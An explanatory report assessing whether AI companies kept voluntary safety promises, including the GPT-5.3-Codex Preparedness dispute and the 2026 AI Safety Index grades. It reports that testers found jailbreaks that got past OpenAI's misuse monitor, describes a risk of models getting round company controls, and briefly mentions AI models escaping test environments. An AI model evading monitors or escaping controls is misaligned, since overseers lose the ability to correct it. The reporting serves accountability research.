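| Published after the summit in Seoul | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
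| No framework | Mistral AI and at least seven other signatories |

Some companies in the second row published their frameworks in the week of the deadline, and xAI published a first version that month. At most twelve of the twenty signatories had a framework by late 2025, so at most 60% had kept this simple promise, even counting those that published late.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, applied a stricter test by checking whether companies had met every component of the commitments. On 19 February 2025 it reported that most had not, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. Meta and xAI are both on METR's list, so the two organisations evidently counted different things. METR records that a document exists, while the Midas Project also looked for the risk-evaluation policies the document was supposed to contain.

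METR includes Cohere's framework in its count, although the framework has little to do with catastrophic risks. Whether Cohere kept its promise to focus on "severe risks" depends on how much weight a reader gives those words. Mistral did not keep its promise to produce a framework, and still had none more than a year after the deadline.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: three promises and one release

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which triggered several commitments in its Preparedness Framework.

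#### Publishing the results

In April 2025, OpenAI promised to "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release". Its framework also requires a description of the safeguards for a model rated High.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published the week the model launched, covers the tests, the reasons for the release and the safeguards, including unflattering results. OpenAI therefore kept this promise. But OpenAI also decides which models are "frontier" and which releases are "major", so it could decline to publish anything about another model without clearly breaking the promise.

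#### Safeguards before certainty

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misuse before the company releases a model rated High. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level, but it applied the High safeguards because it couldn't rule out the possibility. It could have asked for more research before deciding. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the preset marks on all three of OpenAI's hacking benchmarks, which OpenAI regards as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The model succeeded in 80% of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

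OpenAI says the safeguards took several teams months of work. It also required people who often do advanced security work to verify their identities to keep full access. In a test made up of difficult examples, only 24% of the model responses that its monitor flagged were actually harmful or high-risk. The rate in ordinary use may be different, but some legitimate users were bound to lose help they needed.

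OpenAI kept its promise to put safeguards in place. It is impossible to check whether they were sufficient, although OpenAI published evidence of weaknesses. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat the monitor and found six jailbreaks that worked on every sample request. In about ten hours, the UK AI Security Institute built a jailbreak that succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts at each.

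OpenAI still judged the risk sufficiently minimised, mainly because users who got past one safeguard would face others, such as account bans. That may be right, but OpenAI had set no overall pass mark that would let outsiders test the conclusion.

#### The disputed safeguards against misalignment

The third promise led the Midas Project to publicly accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore California's SB 53, by failing to implement safeguards against misalignment. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance".

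The argument is about one row of a table in the framework. In one column, OpenAI lists the precautions for a model with High hacking ability, including safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", and adds no further condition. In the neighbouring column, which describes the risks, OpenAI writes that a model could get round the company's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

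OpenAI says the condition in the risk column also applies to the precaution. It did not consider GPT-5.3-Codex autonomous enough to meet that condition, so on this reading the precaution was never required. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it would clarify the intended meaning in future versions. The April 2025 text was still in force in February 2026.

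Nathan Calvin, general counsel at Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because, he argued, SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a plan of its own choosing, describe it honestly and follow it.

OpenAI's reading fits the table's purpose, because misalignment safeguards would address only one risk in the row, the one involving autonomy. But the critics' reading fits the layout better, because autonomy does not appear in the column for the threshold that triggers the precautions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written ten months before the dispute, also weakly supports the critics' reading. Its summary lists misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High hacking ability, followed by the word "probably".

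If the critics' reading is correct, OpenAI's own description of its safeguards counts against the company. OpenAI was monitoring internal use of the model only after the fact, and it wrote that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment. Its defence therefore depends on the autonomy condition.

The evidence on autonomy was mixed. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in tests by Irregular, an outside security company, but American government testers saw it produce new results after tens of hours of work. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes, and its internal experts confirmed their results.

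OpenAI also handled the two uncertainties differently. It treated the model as High in hacking because it couldn't rule that level out, but it proceeded on autonomy because its substitute tests and experts had not found the ability. If it had applied the first standard to autonomy too, it might well have needed the additional safeguards.

OpenAI broke this promise on the plainer reading of the clause, but the wording also allows the company's defence. No public ruling has settled this, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by clarifying the clause before the release.

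### Promises changed before they applied

Two other cases involve rules that a company changed shortly before they would have mattered.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its rule against releasing any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the new rule allows the release of High models with adequate safeguards. OpenAI said it had removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they played no practical part in its work. In July it released ChatGPT agent, the first system it treated as High in biology.

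That explanation accounts for the labels better than for the change in the rule. The change may have been smaller than it looks, though, because under the old system OpenAI also tested models with their safeguards switched on, so good safeguards might have lowered a dangerous model's rating to medium. Outsiders can't know whether ChatGPT agent would have passed under that system.

In the other case, in May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers, the same month it activated the standard. It argued that jailbreaks were the more likely route to misuse. That is a reason to put more effort into stopping jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that the danger from insiders had fallen.

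The following table classifies the promises in these cases and Mistral's Seoul commitment.

| Promise | When it fell due | What the company did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: publish test findings | February 2026 | Published them in the week of release | Kept |
| OpenAI: protect a High model against misuse | February 2026 | Added safeguards before it was sure of the level | Kept, but sufficiency is impossible to check |
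| OpenAI: protect against misalignment in internal use | When large-scale internal use began | Monitored use after the fact | Broken on the plainer reading; OpenAI disagrees |
| OpenAI: release nothing above medium risk | July 2025 at the latest | Replaced the rule in April | Changed |
| Anthropic: protect weights against sophisticated insiders | May 2025 | Narrowed the standard that month | Changed |
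| Mistral: publish a framework | 10 February 2025 | Published none | Broken |

Mistral doesn't appear to have answered the criticism publicly, and it didn't respond to a 2026 survey of AI companies' safety practices. These six cases are not a fair sample of the industry. Three of them come from a single OpenAI release, and OpenAI is easier to criticise partly because it publishes so much.

### The AI Safety Index

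The survey that Mistral did not answer was part of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, compares nine companies on 37 indicators, which cover what companies do as well as what they promise.

The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, although not every expert graded every area. They graded against fixed descriptions of good practice rather than ranking the companies, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six results on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

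| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | F |
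| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

The table leaves out information sharing, where Anthropic's B+ was the best grade, and existential safety, where no company did better than a D+. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The C is consistent with how the institute converts the other companies' scores to letter grades.

The Index suggests that whether a company publishes a framework is only loosely related to how much harm it causes. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C- for current harms despite having no framework. Meta and xAI, which do have frameworks, received a D- and an F, respectively. The grade combines safety benchmark scores, the strength of some safeguards, and past incidents. Many of those incidents, such as the use of xAI's Grok to generate sexual images of minors, involve harms that safety frameworks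 largely leave to other company rules.

#### What the reviewers found about conduct

The institute's main finding about promises is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the report as suggesting that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

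Under the four-way method, most of these pledges count as "changed". The four cases differ more than the summary suggests. Anthropic replaced a general promise to pause with a much narrower one, while OpenAI still has a rule to halt development at the Critical level. The reviewers objected that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust requirements in response to competitors.

The reviewers also compared written policies with behaviour. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, which left the risks of that period largely unassessed. The reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. They were most critical of Meta, which scored reasonably well for its policy but was enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it.

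#### Objections to the Index

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades don't certify how safely a particular model performs. The institute itself acknowledges that it mostly has to take companies' statements as true. It can't assess the protection of model weights, for example, because companies rarely disclose enough about it. A low grade may therefore reflect secrecy more than poor practice.

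Some indicators also have little to do with keeping commitments. Companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. A company could reasonably reject such a prohibition and still keep every commitment in its framework.

The panel is small, and the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. The Index is also not fully independent of SaferAI's study of frameworks. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence in that area, though its own panel did the grading. Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest frameworks in both assessments, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two projects were entirely separate.

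The evidence also stops in early June 2026, so it does not cover the summer's escapes from test environments or the pauses that followed. Those events are among the best evidence of how OpenAI and Anthropic behave under pressure.

### Which promises companies keep

Companies most reliably keep promises that are easy to keep, visible and good for business. All the figures below except the Seoul one come from the White House study. They count companies with public evidence of keeping a commitment, so the true numbers could be higher for work done privately.

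| Promise | Companies with public evidence |
|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Report uses for which a model is unsuitable | 15 of 16 |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | At most 12 of 20 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |

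Describing what a model can do also advertises it, and joining a forum commits a company to very little, but a programme to detect insider threats costs money and attracts few customers. Such a programme is also easier to keep secret, so the table somewhat exaggerates the difference.

Specific promises are easier to judge than vague ones, but the evidence doesn't show that companies keep them more often. The promise to publish a framework by a fixed date was very specific, yet at least eight signatories still hadn't kept it months after the deadline. Anthropic met most of the dated goals in its Roadmap, though it postponed some and only partly completed another. Companies also have more reason to change a specific rule before it applies, because they can't easily reinterpret it. OpenAI did this with its ban on releases above medium risk, and Anthropic did it with its security standard.

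A simple count of broken promises would also favour companies that make vague promises, because nobody can prove that a vague promise was broken. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was possible only because OpenAI had named a threshold and a precaution. If OpenAI had written "safeguards as appropriate" instead, the Midas Project would have had much less to cite.

The percentage of commitments kept also doesn't reflect how much a company must give up to keep each one. Suppose a company makes nine promises to publish reports and one to hold back a dangerous model. If it publishes every report but releases the model once it is ready, it has kept 90% of its commitments but broken the most important one.

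Promises that require a company to sacrifice something are better evidence of how it will behave, but there are few examples. OpenAI accepted false alarms and restrictions on legitimate users when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, and a delay when it tightened controls on Astra. In both cases it acted before it was certain of the danger, but neither required it to cancel a release.
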